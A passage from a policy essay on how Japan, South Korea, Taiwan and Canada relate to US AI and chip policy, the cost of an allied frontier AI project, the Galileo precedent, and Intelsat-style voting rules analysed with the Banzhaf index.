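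In January 2026 President Trump threatened a 25% tariff because South Korea's parliament had not yet passed the law to fund the deal. The Supreme Court then struck down the emergency tariffs behind much of his earlier pressure. South Korea passed the law in March anyway, creating a corporation to make the investments, as JURIST's *South Korea commits $350 billion to US strategic industries* (2026) reports. Trump still had other tariff powers, including those he was using on cars, so the ruling helped South Korea less than it might seem.

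Security was also hard to separate from investment. In the same White House fact sheet that sets out the investment terms, the United States reaffirms its nuclear protection of South Korea and the presence of its troops there, and South Korea promises to buy $25 billion of American military equipment by 2030. An ally that has to bargain over everything at once can sometimes get things it could not have obtained separately. South Korea gained American approval for its plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines and American support for a process that would lead to civil uranium enrichment.

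### Taiwan's agreement of January 2026

Taiwan mainly promised factories rather than cash. Under the January deal, its companies will invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI capacity, and its government will guarantee at least $250 billion in credit to support further investment, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*. Focus Taiwan reported that the memorandum set no deadline and left the timing to the companies.

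| | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | $550bn | $200bn cash, $150bn for shipbuilding | $250bn from companies, $250bn in credit guarantees |
| Who chooses projects | US president | US president | Mainly the investing companies |
| Who controls the result | US-run companies | US-owned companies (cash part) | Mainly Taiwanese companies |
| Surplus after scheduled repayment | 90% to the US | 90% to the US (cash part) | No split announced |
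| Timing | By 19 January 2029 | At most $20bn of cash a year | No deadline |
| Main pressure to comply | Tariffs, lost interest | Tariffs, lost returns | Chip tariffs that reward US production |

Taiwan's companies keep far more control than Japan's state lenders do, probably because the United States could not run TSMC's Arizona factories without the company's skills. But Taiwan's bargaining power comes from its factories at home, and each one TSMC builds in Arizona makes the United States a little less dependent on them. Japan's lending does not weaken its position in the same way, since a loan for a gas plant leaves Tokyo Electron's place in the chip industry unchanged.

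The tariff rules encourage this. While a Taiwanese company is building an American plant, it may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned output without paying future chip duties. Once the plant is complete, the allowance falls to 1.5 times. A company whose plant made 100 wafers could then import another 150 duty-free, so 40% of the total would be American-made. In January the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, set a much larger goal of moving 40% of Taiwan's whole chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible.

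This formula also matters to South Korea, because the White House promised it chip tariffs no worse than those in any later deal with a partner whose chip trade was at least as large. In practice, that means Taiwan. Samsung and SK Hynix may therefore face a similar choice between building in America and paying tariffs.

### Where the money has gone

Japan's announced projects come to roughly $130 billion, a little under a quarter of its pledge. According to VOA, the first group, from February 2026, totals $36 billion, and the second includes up to $40 billion for small nuclear reactors and up to $33 billion for gas generation. In October Japan added up to $21 billion for two chip factories in New York. About four fifths of the total is for electricity and about a sixth is for chips, while none is for developing a frontier model.

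Even so, much of the electricity is for AI. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* describes $33.3 billion of Japanese funding for 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation in Ohio, which would supply a ten-gigawatt data centre development. A subsidiary of the Japanese company SoftBank is building the power supply, so some of the business goes to Japan, but the computers will be in Ohio and subject to American law.

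The chip factories will help AI less directly. The American manufacturer GlobalFoundries will run them and make chips for cars, industrial systems and communications networks, according to *GlobalFoundries to run two Japan-funded fabs as US stake rises to 7%* (Dina, 2026). The first should open in 2029, and the partners will decide on the second by the end of 2028. Japanese companies will get orders for equipment and materials, and the chipmaker Renesas plans to buy some of the output, according to *U.S. chip project significant for Japan-U.S. AI edge* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026). In a separate agreement, the US government will receive about 4% of GlobalFoundries. The Japanese money also allows American subsidies meant for the company's expansion to go to other chip investments, according to *GlobalFoundries to open 2 new chip plants in New York* (Associated Press, 2026).

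South Korea's first big project is even more closely tied to AI. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea, US unveil 3 investments in energy projects* that South Korea will provide all the investment for a $22.3 billion gas plant in Texas that supplies data centres directly, while American developers lead the project. The plant's capacity of almost 6.5 gigawatts is more than Belfield expected a single frontier training run to need in 2030. South Korea will therefore pay to power enough computing for a frontier project, but it will have no vote on what the computers are used for and no guaranteed access to the results.

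South Korea would gain more from a nuclear plan of up to $120 billion, which includes two reactors of Korean design, an opening in a market that a legal settlement had restricted, and a stake of 5 to 10% in the American reactor company Westinghouse. The two governments already describe the plan differently. President Trump said it included eight reactors, while South Korea's industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, said final decisions would follow reviews and votes in parliament.

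These agreements reduce what Japan and South Korea could demand in return for joining an AI project. Both memoranda list AI among the permitted sectors, and Japan has about $420 billion left to assign, which would buy about 11 gigawatts of data centre capacity at Epoch AI's estimate of the cost. The US president could select AI data centres and ask Japan to fund them on terms that give Japan no say over the models. The United States would then have little reason to offer Japan votes in return for its money.

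MacAskill's plan, by contrast, would give founders votes on major decisions and a share of profits in proportion to what they invested. Japan and South Korea have accepted much worse terms. They would probably sign quickly if Washington offered such a plan, but would have trouble holding out for it if Washington did not. Japan has one small precedent for working with the United States on AI itself. It became the first international partner in the Genesis Mission, a US programme to speed up science with AI, through a $1 billion partnership described in the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*.

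### South Korea's and Japan's own AI

South Korea has gone further than most middle powers in building sovereign AI, meaning AI it can keep using and directing without another state's permission. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage, to develop national foundation models. The government offered them computing power, data and help with recruitment. It set a target of 95% of the performance of leading foreign models and planned to eliminate teams in stages.

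In January 2026 the ministry dropped NC AI and Naver Cloud. Naver's model had performed well, but the ministry ruled that it was not independent enough because it used a component with weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. This was a strict test, since published weights can't be switched off from abroad and Naver's model would have kept working in a dispute with China. The ministry evidently wanted South Korean engineers to know how to build the whole system themselves.

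In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 processors, about 50,000 for the government and the rest for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. That is more than half the number the EU wants for all five of its gigafactories, though South Korea has about a ninth of the EU's population. An American order like the one in June 2026 would not stop a Korean model from running on Korean machines. An order stopping new processors would hurt South Korea, but Nvidia needs Korean memory to make them, so Seoul is better protected than most of Nvidia's customers.

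South Korea would give up less than France would by joining a joint project. Its national models are probably still far too small to need the project's approval under MacAskill's plan, so Seoul could sign and keep its programme at its present size. It would lose the option of making the programme much larger later, and South Korean companies might reasonably want guaranteed access to the joint model's weights in exchange.

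Japan has spent less on models and more on chips. Since 2024 its economy ministry has paid for computing for domestic developers through its GENIAC programme. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported a plan to spend about ¥1 trillion (roughly $6 billion) over five years on a new venture involving SoftBank and the developer Preferred Networks. Anthropic spent more than that on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. The money could produce good models for Japanese factories, robots and public offices, but it won't produce one that can compete with frontier models.

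Rapidus, a company that Toyota, Sony and six other Japanese firms set up in 2022, is the more ambitious project. It made trial two-nanometre transistors in Hokkaido in 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027. By late 2025 the government had provided or planned about ¥2.9 trillion in support, close to what Japan may now put into the two GlobalFoundries plants. If Rapidus succeeds, Japan could make advanced processors even if war closed Taiwan's factories. Japan would still partly depend on the United States, because the process comes from the American company IBM, and Washington could use its export rules to claim control over some of the output.

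### Does the chip industry protect Taiwan?

Many people in Taiwan think that its chip industry helps prevent a war, an idea that the journalist Craig Addison called the "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. China might hold back because an invasion would wreck factories that its own economy uses, and the United States might intervene because it needs those factories.

American export controls have weakened the argument about China. Chinese companies still buy many ordinary chips from Taiwan, but the controls stop TSMC from making their most advanced AI processors, so a halt in production would harm American AI more than Chinese AI. If Beijing believed that AGI was close and that Americans would reach it first, it might see the factories as a target. The damage from a war would still be a strong reason not to attack them, but losing the chips would no longer add much to the damage China suffered.

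The argument about American help depends on the United States continuing to need Taiwan's factories. In September 2025 Lutnick argued instead that relying on Taiwan's chips would leave the United States unable to defend the island, and proposed that half of the chips for American use be made in American plants. He has a point, since a country that ran short of processors early in a blockade would struggle to defend Taiwan. But as production moves, the United States also has less reason to help.

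Taiwan's government has tried to limit the leverage it loses as TSMC manufactures more abroad. In late 2025 officials described an "N-2" rule, under which TSMC's overseas factories can use only manufacturing processes at least two generations behind its newest in Taiwan. The rule does less to keep AI chip production in Taiwan, because AI chip designers often choose a process that is already a generation or more old. Nvidia's Blackwell processors, for example, use a four-nanometre process that TSMC runs in Arizona. Taiwan could therefore lose much of its leverage over AI even if it keeps its technical lead.

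TSMC's plans make that loss more likely, although they will take years to carry out. In July 2026 the company added $100 billion to its American investments, bringing the total to $265 billion and 12 factories and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The department credits the January trade deal, while TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, pointed to strong demand from American customers. Both explanations are probably right. Packaging matters because a processor made in Arizona gives the United States little independence if TSMC has to send it to Taiwan for assembly with its memory.

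In return, Taiwan got lower tariffs and preferential treatment for its chips. The American summaries of the 2026 agreements contain no new promise to defend Taiwan. Taiwan may have judged that refusing would lose it more goodwill than the factories were worth, and it might have been right. A joint project would be its best chance to ask for something more lasting, if it took part in the talks.

### Should Taiwan be a founding member?

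None of MacAskill's nine founders formally recognises Taiwan as a state. The United States deals with Taiwan through nominally unofficial bodies, the American Institute in Taiwan and a Taiwanese representative office in Washington. The USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* presents their February 2026 deal as one between these bodies and refers to "the Taiwan side" instead of naming a government. This works well enough between two parties, but a treaty among ten governments would be harder because each would have to decide what Taiwan's signature meant.

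Belfield would include Taiwan from the start. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, would admit it only later, as "Chinese Taipei", to make room for China. Taiwan would then have the shares and votes of an ordinary member, but no shutdown switch and no part of the encrypted weights. It would also host none of the project's data centres, because MacAskill puts them all on founders' territory.

Yet the plan relies heavily on Taiwanese cooperation. MacAskill's reasons for the United States to join include first claim on advanced chips, an expansion of TSMC's capacity, and promises by suppliers outside the project not to sell to countries that break the project's rules. Members could also buy frontier chips. If China joined, Taiwan might end up making advanced chips for the country that threatens to invade it, under rules it had no part in writing.

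If Taiwan were excluded, it could hardly cut off chip exports in protest. It would more likely keep making separate deals with Washington, as it did in January. The United States would then have its own arrangement for Taiwanese chips outside the project, and could threaten to leave the project without risking its supply. Excluding Taiwan would therefore weaken Taiwan and also make it harder for the other founders to restrain the United States, which is what MacAskill wants them to do.

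Including China might still be worth it. It would reduce the danger of a race, and Taiwan has as much to gain as anyone from making war less likely. MacAskill is probably right that a founding seat for Taiwan would be an obstacle to China's joining. Both belong to the World Trade Organization, but Taiwan had to wait for China to enter and followed three weeks later, in January 2002, whereas founding membership in the AI project would put Taiwan in before China.

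It is much less clear that China would join even if Taiwan stayed out. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and its allies would hold the rest of the encrypted weights. A Chinese government that refused to depend on American chips would have little reason to depend on an American-led AGI. Leaving Taiwan out would give up useful support in exchange for a small chance that China would join, so Belfield's choice to include Taiwan looks better unless Beijing shows serious interest.

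An AI project could include Taiwan without asking anyone to recognise it as a state. Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand already sit with Taiwan on the Extended Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna, which Taiwan joined in 2002 as a "fishing entity". Taiwan has a vote there although it is not a party to the treaty. The project's founders could set up a similar body for chip supply and give Taiwan a vote in it, along with guaranteed access to the project's models. Beijing would object, but Taiwan would have some rights in writing before the chip factories in Arizona were finished.

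## What does Canada want, and could the allies build frontier AI without the United States?

Canada depends on the United States at least as heavily as Japan and South Korea do, but its government has spent 2026 looking for other partners. The United States has long bought roughly three quarters of Canada's exports, and the two countries run North America's air defences together. About 80% of Canadian internet traffic passes through American territory, according to *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (McLauchlan, 2026). President Trump has repeatedly talked of making Canada the 51st state, according to DW. If the allies tried to build frontier AI without the United States, Canada would be one of the most likely to join.

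### Why Canada wants more partners

Prime Minister Mark Carney explained the policy at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Carney (2026) argued in *Davos 2026* that great powers had begun using tariffs and supply chains as weapons. A middle power that negotiates alone with a hegemon, he argued, does so "from weakness" and ends up competing with other middle powers to be the most accommodating. He said Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies.

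By Horn and Wolinsky's reasoning, joint bargaining is worth more to Canada than to the Netherlands, where ASML is based, because most of what Canada could bring to an AI project is also available elsewhere. Britain has good researchers, for example, and Norway has cheap electricity.

Carney described "variable geometry", in which Canada joins different coalitions for different problems, and compared the cost of more autonomy to an insurance premium that several countries can share. He did not propose leaving American arrangements. Canada remains in the Five Eyes and attended the launch of Pax Silica as a guest. No European partner could replace Canada's American customers or Nvidia's chips, so a break with the United States would hurt Canada far more than it helped.

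### Canada's own AI

Canada trained or employed several of the people who invented modern AI, including Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montréal and Richard Sutton in Edmonton, but American companies have often been the first to sell the results. *Canada's place at the AI frontier* (Forster, 2026) reports that Canada attracted US$4.3 billion of private AI investment in 2025, about 1.5% of the American figure. Carney has named Canada, France, China and the United States as the four countries at the forefront of AI. Sean Mullin, a former adviser in the Prime Minister's Office, told Forster that China and the United States were "in a league of their own" and that Canada and France could claim a place in the next tier.

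The government's sovereign compute programme is small by frontier standards. McLauchlan reports that Canada has set aside C$890 million for a public AI supercomputer and expects to choose its builder in early 2027. At Epoch AI's estimate of construction costs, the money would buy less than 20 megawatts of AI data centre. That could help university researchers a great deal, but Belfield expected a frontier training run in 2030 to need about 250 times as much power.

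Canada's larger investment is in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI for businesses and governments that want control over their data. In October 2026 the government committed up to C$1.6 billion to it. *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence* (Chang, 2026) gives this as about US$1.14 billion. Under the conditions that the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) set out in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, the company must stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there and spend at least C$1.7 billion on more Canadian computing by 2030. The government will pay in stages as the company meets its commitments.

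*Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) puts Cohere's valuation at $36 billion. If that is in Canadian dollars, as the investment is, the government's stake will be at most about 4.4%. The conditions on the investment probably give the government more influence than its shares do. Nvidia is also investing, so even Canada's main sovereign AI company has an American supplier among its owners.

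These choices suggest that Canada would want a US-led joint project to let Cohere keep training models, run some of the data centres on Canadian electricity, and keep a copy of the weights in Canada. The copy of the weights matters more to Canada than to most allies, because remote access would depend on a government whose president has questioned whether Canada should be a separate country. Canada would probably still join if it got most of this, since an American project that excluded it would leave it just as exposed and with less say.

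### The partnership with Europe

At a summit in Montréal on 30 October 2026, Canada and the EU launched the Alliance for the Future. They want Canada to become the EU's first "associate member", according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026), but they have yet to work out what that would involve. In their *Joint Statement* (2026), they also promise to work together on cloud services, computing, data and models. *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray* (Scott, 2026) lists a digital trade agreement and closer cooperation between regulators among the other results.

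The most concrete step for AI was Canada joining EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body. Canadian researchers and companies can now apply to use JUPITER, a German supercomputer with about 24,000 AI processors. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told McLauchlan that the planned Canadian machine could later join the same network.

Anton Leicht, who studies AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, considers this kind of cooperation an obvious first move but doubts that it will reduce American influence. "No amount of cooperation that doesn't result in massive buildouts will help" while the United States builds gigawatt-scale clusters, Leicht says in TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026). EuroHPC's whole budget of €8.2 billion would cover Anthropic's computing bill for about three months. But the partnership does provide an organisation in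 which Canada and 38 other states already share machines, which would save time if they later decided to spend much more.

### Two plans for a shared model

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that gives its authors' own views, makes a hopeful and mainly economic case for building a frontier model together. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, like writing a book, while the cost of running it rises with the number of users, like printing copies. Countries can therefore share the cost of training and then run the model separately. If five countries split a $10 billion development bill equally, each pays $2 billion and can still keep its hospital records on its own machines.

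The reasoning is sound, but the article probably understates the cost. Its estimate for training today's leading models is hundreds of millions of dollars, but the partners would also have to pay for experiments and other research, which in 2024 cost OpenAI far more than its final training runs.

The article also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. The count includes a French scientist who has spent ten years at Google in California. An allied project might attract such people home, but most of them would need a very good reason to move.

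In June 2026, during the Anthropic suspension, *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimated that building frontier AI without the United States would cost about $500 billion over four years. Chips and data centres would take $275–300 billion of that, and staff about $65 billion. Another $80 billion would go to maintaining support from voters and industry, through measures such as electricity subsidies and payments to regions that host data centres. The rest would pay for rented computing, energy, foreign coding agents and the purchase of existing AI companies.

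The first members would be the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht would keep the invitation open to Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts that they would reliably join because they value their ties with Washington too much. A small group of well-known researchers would run the project like a private company, and each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with it. If all went well, the project might deploy a frontier model about two years after starting.

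Leicht does not expect any of this to happen. The essay is partly a challenge to governments that talk about sovereign frontier AI without facing its cost. Leicht admits its numbers are rough guesses, but they look reasonable for the largest item. By Epoch AI's estimate, the five to six gigawatts Leicht has in mind would cost $190–228 billion. Leicht adds a premium because the project would be new to building data centres and buying chips in a crowded market.

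### How far short the allies are

The table compares Leicht's requirements with what the allies have or plan. The figures for Europe's gigafactories and for Noetra, a Japanese venture that builds models for robots and factories, come from Brookings.

| | The project would need | Allies have or plan | American comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 3 million | 24,000 in JUPITER; up to 700,000 in seven EU gigafactories; 260,000 for South Korea; 27,500 for Noetra | 72% of world AI compute since 2022 |
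| Money | About $125bn a year | Up to €10bn of public money and at least €20bn of private money for the gigafactories in total | Over $700bn of capital spending by five companies in 2026 |
| Technical staff | About 3,000, including 150 senior researchers | Teams at Mistral, Cohere and smaller companies | Thousands at each leading developer |

The allied chips add up to about a million, a third of what the project would need, or a quarter without Japan and South Korea. Most of these chips are not yet running, and many would belong to companies with other uses for them. EU governments would have to take the gigafactories away from the European businesses they are meant to serve.

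Money is less of an obstacle than the table suggests. Spending $125 billion a year would take about half a percent of the combined GDP of the EU, Canada and Australia. Germany alone approved a €500 billion infrastructure fund in 2025, though it will spend the money over 12 years. Getting the governments to agree would be harder. Brookings notes that changes to the EU's long-term budget need the consent of every member state, and that opponents would probably challenge new joint borrowing in court.

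A slow start would be especially damaging. If world AI computing capacity keeps growing at its recent rate, a cluster that arrives a year late will have only about 30% of the share of world capacity it would have had on time. Chips alone also don't guarantee success. Leicht points out that xAI owns one of the world's largest clusters but now rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

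The project would also need American AI to get started. Leicht expects AI agents to do most of the work at a frontier developer by 2027, but a new project would have no good enough agents of its own and would have to buy them from its competitors. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. The project's whole timetable depends on these agents, yet Leicht budgets only $3 billion for them.

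### The Cohere–Aleph Alpha merger

Cohere's merger with the German developer Aleph Alpha is the first large case of AI companies from allied countries combining across the Atlantic. They announced a partnership in April 2026, and the Schwarz Group, a German retailer that had invested in Aleph Alpha, promised $600 million (Goldman 2026, *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*). In September they signed a merger agreement, which still needed regulators' approval. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher 2026) values the merger at $20 billion.

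Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, calls the merged company the largest AI company outside the United States and China. If its $36 billion valuation is in Canadian dollars, that is about US$26 billion, or just over 1% of the valuation in Anthropic's leaked prospectus. The merger will help the company sell to cautious governments, but it is still far too small to pay for a frontier project.

The terms also show how hard further mergers could be. The merged company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026). Six weeks after the signing, Canada made its investment conditional on the company staying Canadian. Leicht's plan would instead absorb Cohere and Mistral with little regard for their existing structure, because neither has come close to the frontier and top researchers would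 not want to join a continuation of either. The Canadian and French governments would have to let a new organisation dismantle companies they have spent years promoting.

Buying allied AI companies has also become more expensive. In June, Leicht budgeted $25 billion to buy the useful half of the allied AI sector, but by November that amount would barely have bought Cohere alone.

Brookings describes the same rivalry inside Europe, where governments compete over which country hosts the computers, whose company leads and who gets the jobs. Two headquarters are a tolerable compromise for a software company, but a project with three million chips and a dozen governments would face many more such demands, and meeting each one would make the project slower or more expensive.

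### Would Washington sell the chips?

Nvidia would have to supply most of the processors, and the US government could block the sales with a licensing rule. Leicht thinks an administration that restricts models would be unlikely to let allies buy unlimited chips to build the same models themselves.

Washington may already have begun to discourage separate efforts. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter to governments, reported by Reuters in August 2026, which states that joining Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target appears to be a Chinese-led AI organisation, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. But the draft does not mention China, so an official could easily apply its wording to an allied AI project.

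Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the members would stop supplying the lithography machines, materials and perhaps memory that American AI needs if the United States stopped selling chips to the project. Both bans would hurt Nvidia, which could press the White House to lift the American one. A threat made to protect existing trade is more believable than one made to extract something new. Washington might also prefer to tolerate the project if it expected it to fail.

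Even so, Leicht's first three members could give the project only weak protection. They could withhold ASML's machines, but this would take effect slowly. They could not withhold South Korea's memory chips, because Leicht does not expect South Korea to join. Using supply threats to protect the project would also leave the allies with less to offer in exchange for other things they want, such as guaranteed access to American models.

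### Is a model a few months behind good enough?

The allies could instead build a "fast follower", a developer that stays some months behind the leaders at a fraction of the cost. Leicht thinks that if American models remain available, allies should buy them instead and spend the savings on using them well. If the United States keeps its best models for itself, Leicht thinks a follower's weaker models will not protect a country against rivals that have the best ones, and the follower will fall further behind because it can no longer study the leaders' products.

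This leaves out a temporary cut-off like the June suspension. A six-month-old model would have been good enough for most offices then, but not for a team defending a bank against attackers with newer AI. Leicht's argument is convincing for cyber defence and intelligence, but most government and business work does not require the world's best model every day.

Leicht's *Import Imperatives* mainly argues for buying frontier AI from abroad, but it allows that a developer behind the frontier, such as Mistral, could serve as a shared fallback for European allies. The political danger is that a government that has put a few hundred million into a national champion may convince itself it has solved the problem, and may force its hospitals and companies to use a worse product to keep the company in business.

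### Buying access, or downloading it

*Import Imperatives* recommends long-term agreements between governments and AI developers. An agreement would guarantee the state a certain amount of service and set minimum terms for the country's businesses. Leicht distinguishes three risks that an agreement should cover.

- **Higher prices or worse versions.** Customers can protect themselves by making it easy to switch developers.
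- **Rationing.** Every request uses computing power, so a developer that runs short may serve its home market first. Buying from several suppliers in different countries helps, as does some computing capacity at home.
- **A complete cut-off.** Secure local data centres and a fallback model can protect the most important uses, but no affordable measure protects a whole economy.

Contracts deal well with the first two risks but badly with the third. Leicht described a cut-off as a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporter's reputation, but a US government order caused one in June. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped, because Anthropic was bound by the order. Only a promise from the US government, of the kind the EU sought, could have helped.

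Open-weight models have almost the opposite strengths. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best of them, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap is wider for some tasks. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. Once a ministry has downloaded the weights, neither Washington nor Beijing can take them back, though the ministry still needs chips to run them.

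But it cannot count on getting the next version. Leicht asks whether Chinese companies will keep publishing their best work once other countries rely on it, and American companies may struggle to make money from models they give away. Security officials also worry that a Chinese model might contain hidden weaknesses, which testers cannot fully rule out.

Free models make it much harder to justify an allied project that trails the frontier. If the allies spent years and tens of billions of dollars to get within three months of the frontier, their model would only match what anyone can already download. They would be paying for a model that they could trust in a power station and improve without relying on China. That is worth something, but probably much less than $500 billion. A cheaper plan would be to buy American models for everyday use, keep tested open-weight models ready on local machines,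 and pay a company such as Cohere or Mistral to retain the skills to train a replacement if China stops releasing its models.

### What Galileo cost, and what it won

An allied project might still be worth starting to strengthen the allies' bargaining position, since a better alternative to a deal raised their share in the Nash example. Europe has tried something similar with satellite navigation.

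By the late 1990s Europeans relied on GPS, which was free but belonged to the American military. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and European governments feared that it could degrade or switch off the signal in a crisis. They also wanted a share of the satellite navigation industry. The European Commission proposed a separate civilian system, Galileo, in 1999. French President Jacques Chirac warned in 2001 that Europe would become a vassal of the United States if it did not build Galileo.

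American officials said that Europe did not need a second satellite navigation system. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to NATO defence ministers that Galileo could interfere with GPS's military uses. One of Galileo's planned signals would overlap with a new American military signal, so US forces could not jam Galileo on a battlefield without also jamming their own signal. EU ministers released the development money anyway in March 2002.

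The United States and the EU settled in June 2004. The EU moved Galileo's signal away from the American military one, which let the United States jam Galileo locally. In return, the United States accepted Galileo and agreed to a common civilian signal, so that one cheap receiver could use both systems. The United States moved from objecting to cooperating when Europe had launched no Galileo satellites and committed only a fraction of the eventual cost.

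Building Galileo went much worse. The Commission expected to spend a little over €3 billion, with private investors paying much of it, and to have the system working in 2008. The private consortium collapsed in 2007, partly because its companies could not agree on who would do what, while Germany, Italy and Spain argued over ground stations, and taxpayers had to cover the cost. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, eight years late, and had cost about €10 billion by 2020.

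Europe could tolerate the delay because satellite positioning was just as useful eight years later, whereas a frontier model that late would be worthless. Europe could also build the satellites itself, while an allied AI project would need American chips from the start. The allies may therefore find it easier to repeat Europe's success in negotiating than its success in building the system. If they jointly committed the first $20 billion or so and began hiring, Washington might offer better terms before they had to raise the rest, though it could respond by withholding the chips.

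British companies helped to build Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, but when Britain left the EU it lost access to the encrypted signal for governments and armed forces. It planned to build its own system but gave up in 2020. If Canada were an associate member of the EU, it could be in a similar position in an allied AI project, so it would need written rights to the model from both the EU and the United States.

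## How could ownership and votes be divided?

A government's share of a project can be very different from its power over it. If one government holds 51% of the votes and another 49%, and a simple majority decides everything, the second has no power. An ally that put billions into a joint AI project would need to examine the voting rules as closely as the size of its share.

MacAskill models his plan on Intelsat, an international satellite consortium set up in 1964, which gave allies votes but gave the United States a majority. Belfield prefers the model of the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies pay and give their views but do not vote.

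### Intelsat's rules of 1964

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a global system of communications satellites alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it chose to share one largely to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and extend American influence in developing countries. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to represent the United States and work with other countries. The allies joined under interim agreements in August 1964.

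Each member had a quota, which fixed its share of the costs, ownership and votes. Negotiators based the quotas on expected use of the satellites, which they estimated from telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, so calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico raised the American quota.

Forethought gives the initial American quota as 60.1%, but the treaty text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists 61.0%. A legal note from the time, *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), has the same figure, and the 19 original quotas add up to 100% only if the American one is 61.0%. The difference determines whether the United States was sure to keep its majority. Later members could take up to 17% of the votes, with the original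 members' quotas shrinking in proportion, which would have reduced an American quota of 60.1% to as little as 49.9%, but one of 61.0% to no less than 50.6%.

That majority was enough for routine decisions. But on 14 kinds of important decision, including satellite designs, budgets, large contracts and COMSAT's fee as manager, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 points. The United States therefore needed 12.5 points of allied support. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 points for some of these, mainly decisions on early budgets, contracts, launches and the choice of satellite for global coverage. It stayed at 12.5 points for others, such as COMSAT's fee and the price of using the satellites.

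Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points. The United States had insisted on including them as a counterweight to the European countries, which had negotiated as a bloc. If Europe refused, the United States could seek their support instead after 60 days.

The allies could also have blocked any decision, even a routine one, by staying away from meetings. A meeting was valid only if members with at least 8.5 points attended in addition to the largest member, the United States, so nearly all the allies would have had to stay away.

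### Measuring voting power

The American lawyer John Banzhaf popularised a way to measure how much power voting rules give each member. In 1965 he showed that North Hempstead, a town with 21 of the 115 votes on a New York county board, could never change the result. Any two of the three larger voters could win without it, and no single larger voter could win with its help. The Banzhaf index lists every combination of voters that could pass a proposal and counts how often each voter is decisive, meaning the proposal would fail if that voter changed sides. A voter's power is its share of all the decisive positions.

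For Intelsat, suppose that Europe votes as one bloc with 30.5 points, and Canada, Australia and Japan vote as another with 8.5.

| In favour | Votes | 12.5-point rule (73.5 needed) | 8.5-point rule (69.5 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Europe | 91.5 | Passes; both decisive | Passes; both decisive |
| US and the other three | 69.5 | Fails | Passes; both blocs decisive |
| Everyone | 100 | Passes; US and Europe decisive | Passes; only the US decisive |
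| Europe and the other three | 39 | Fails | Fails |

Under the 12.5-point rule, the United States and Europe are each decisive twice and the other three never are, so the United States and Europe each have half the power, even though the United States has twice as many votes. Under the 8.5-point rule, the United States is decisive three times and each of the other blocs once, which gives the United States three fifths of the power and the other blocs one fifth each. The United States could therefore reduce Europe's share from half to one fifth by waiting two months, without gaining any votes.

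Europe's half share depended on its members voting together. If Britain, France or Germany had sided with the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, that group would have had more than the 12.5 points it needed from allies. The 60-day rule became a little less useful to the United States as new members joined, because the required 8.5 points stayed fixed while the quotas of Canada, Australia and Japan shrank. Those three soon needed another member's support to reach 8.5.

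The index treats every combination of voters as equally likely and leaves out everything that happens before a vote. In practice, Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. They may have compromised because they could all work out who would win a vote, in which case the voting rules still influenced the result.

COMSAT also had an advantage that the index does not measure. It managed the system as well as casting the American votes, so it drafted budgets and recommended satellite designs and then voted on them. An American AI company that trained the joint model would have a similar advantage even without a vote, because its engineers would write most of the proposals and would know far more about the model than the governments supervising them.

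### The American share after 1973

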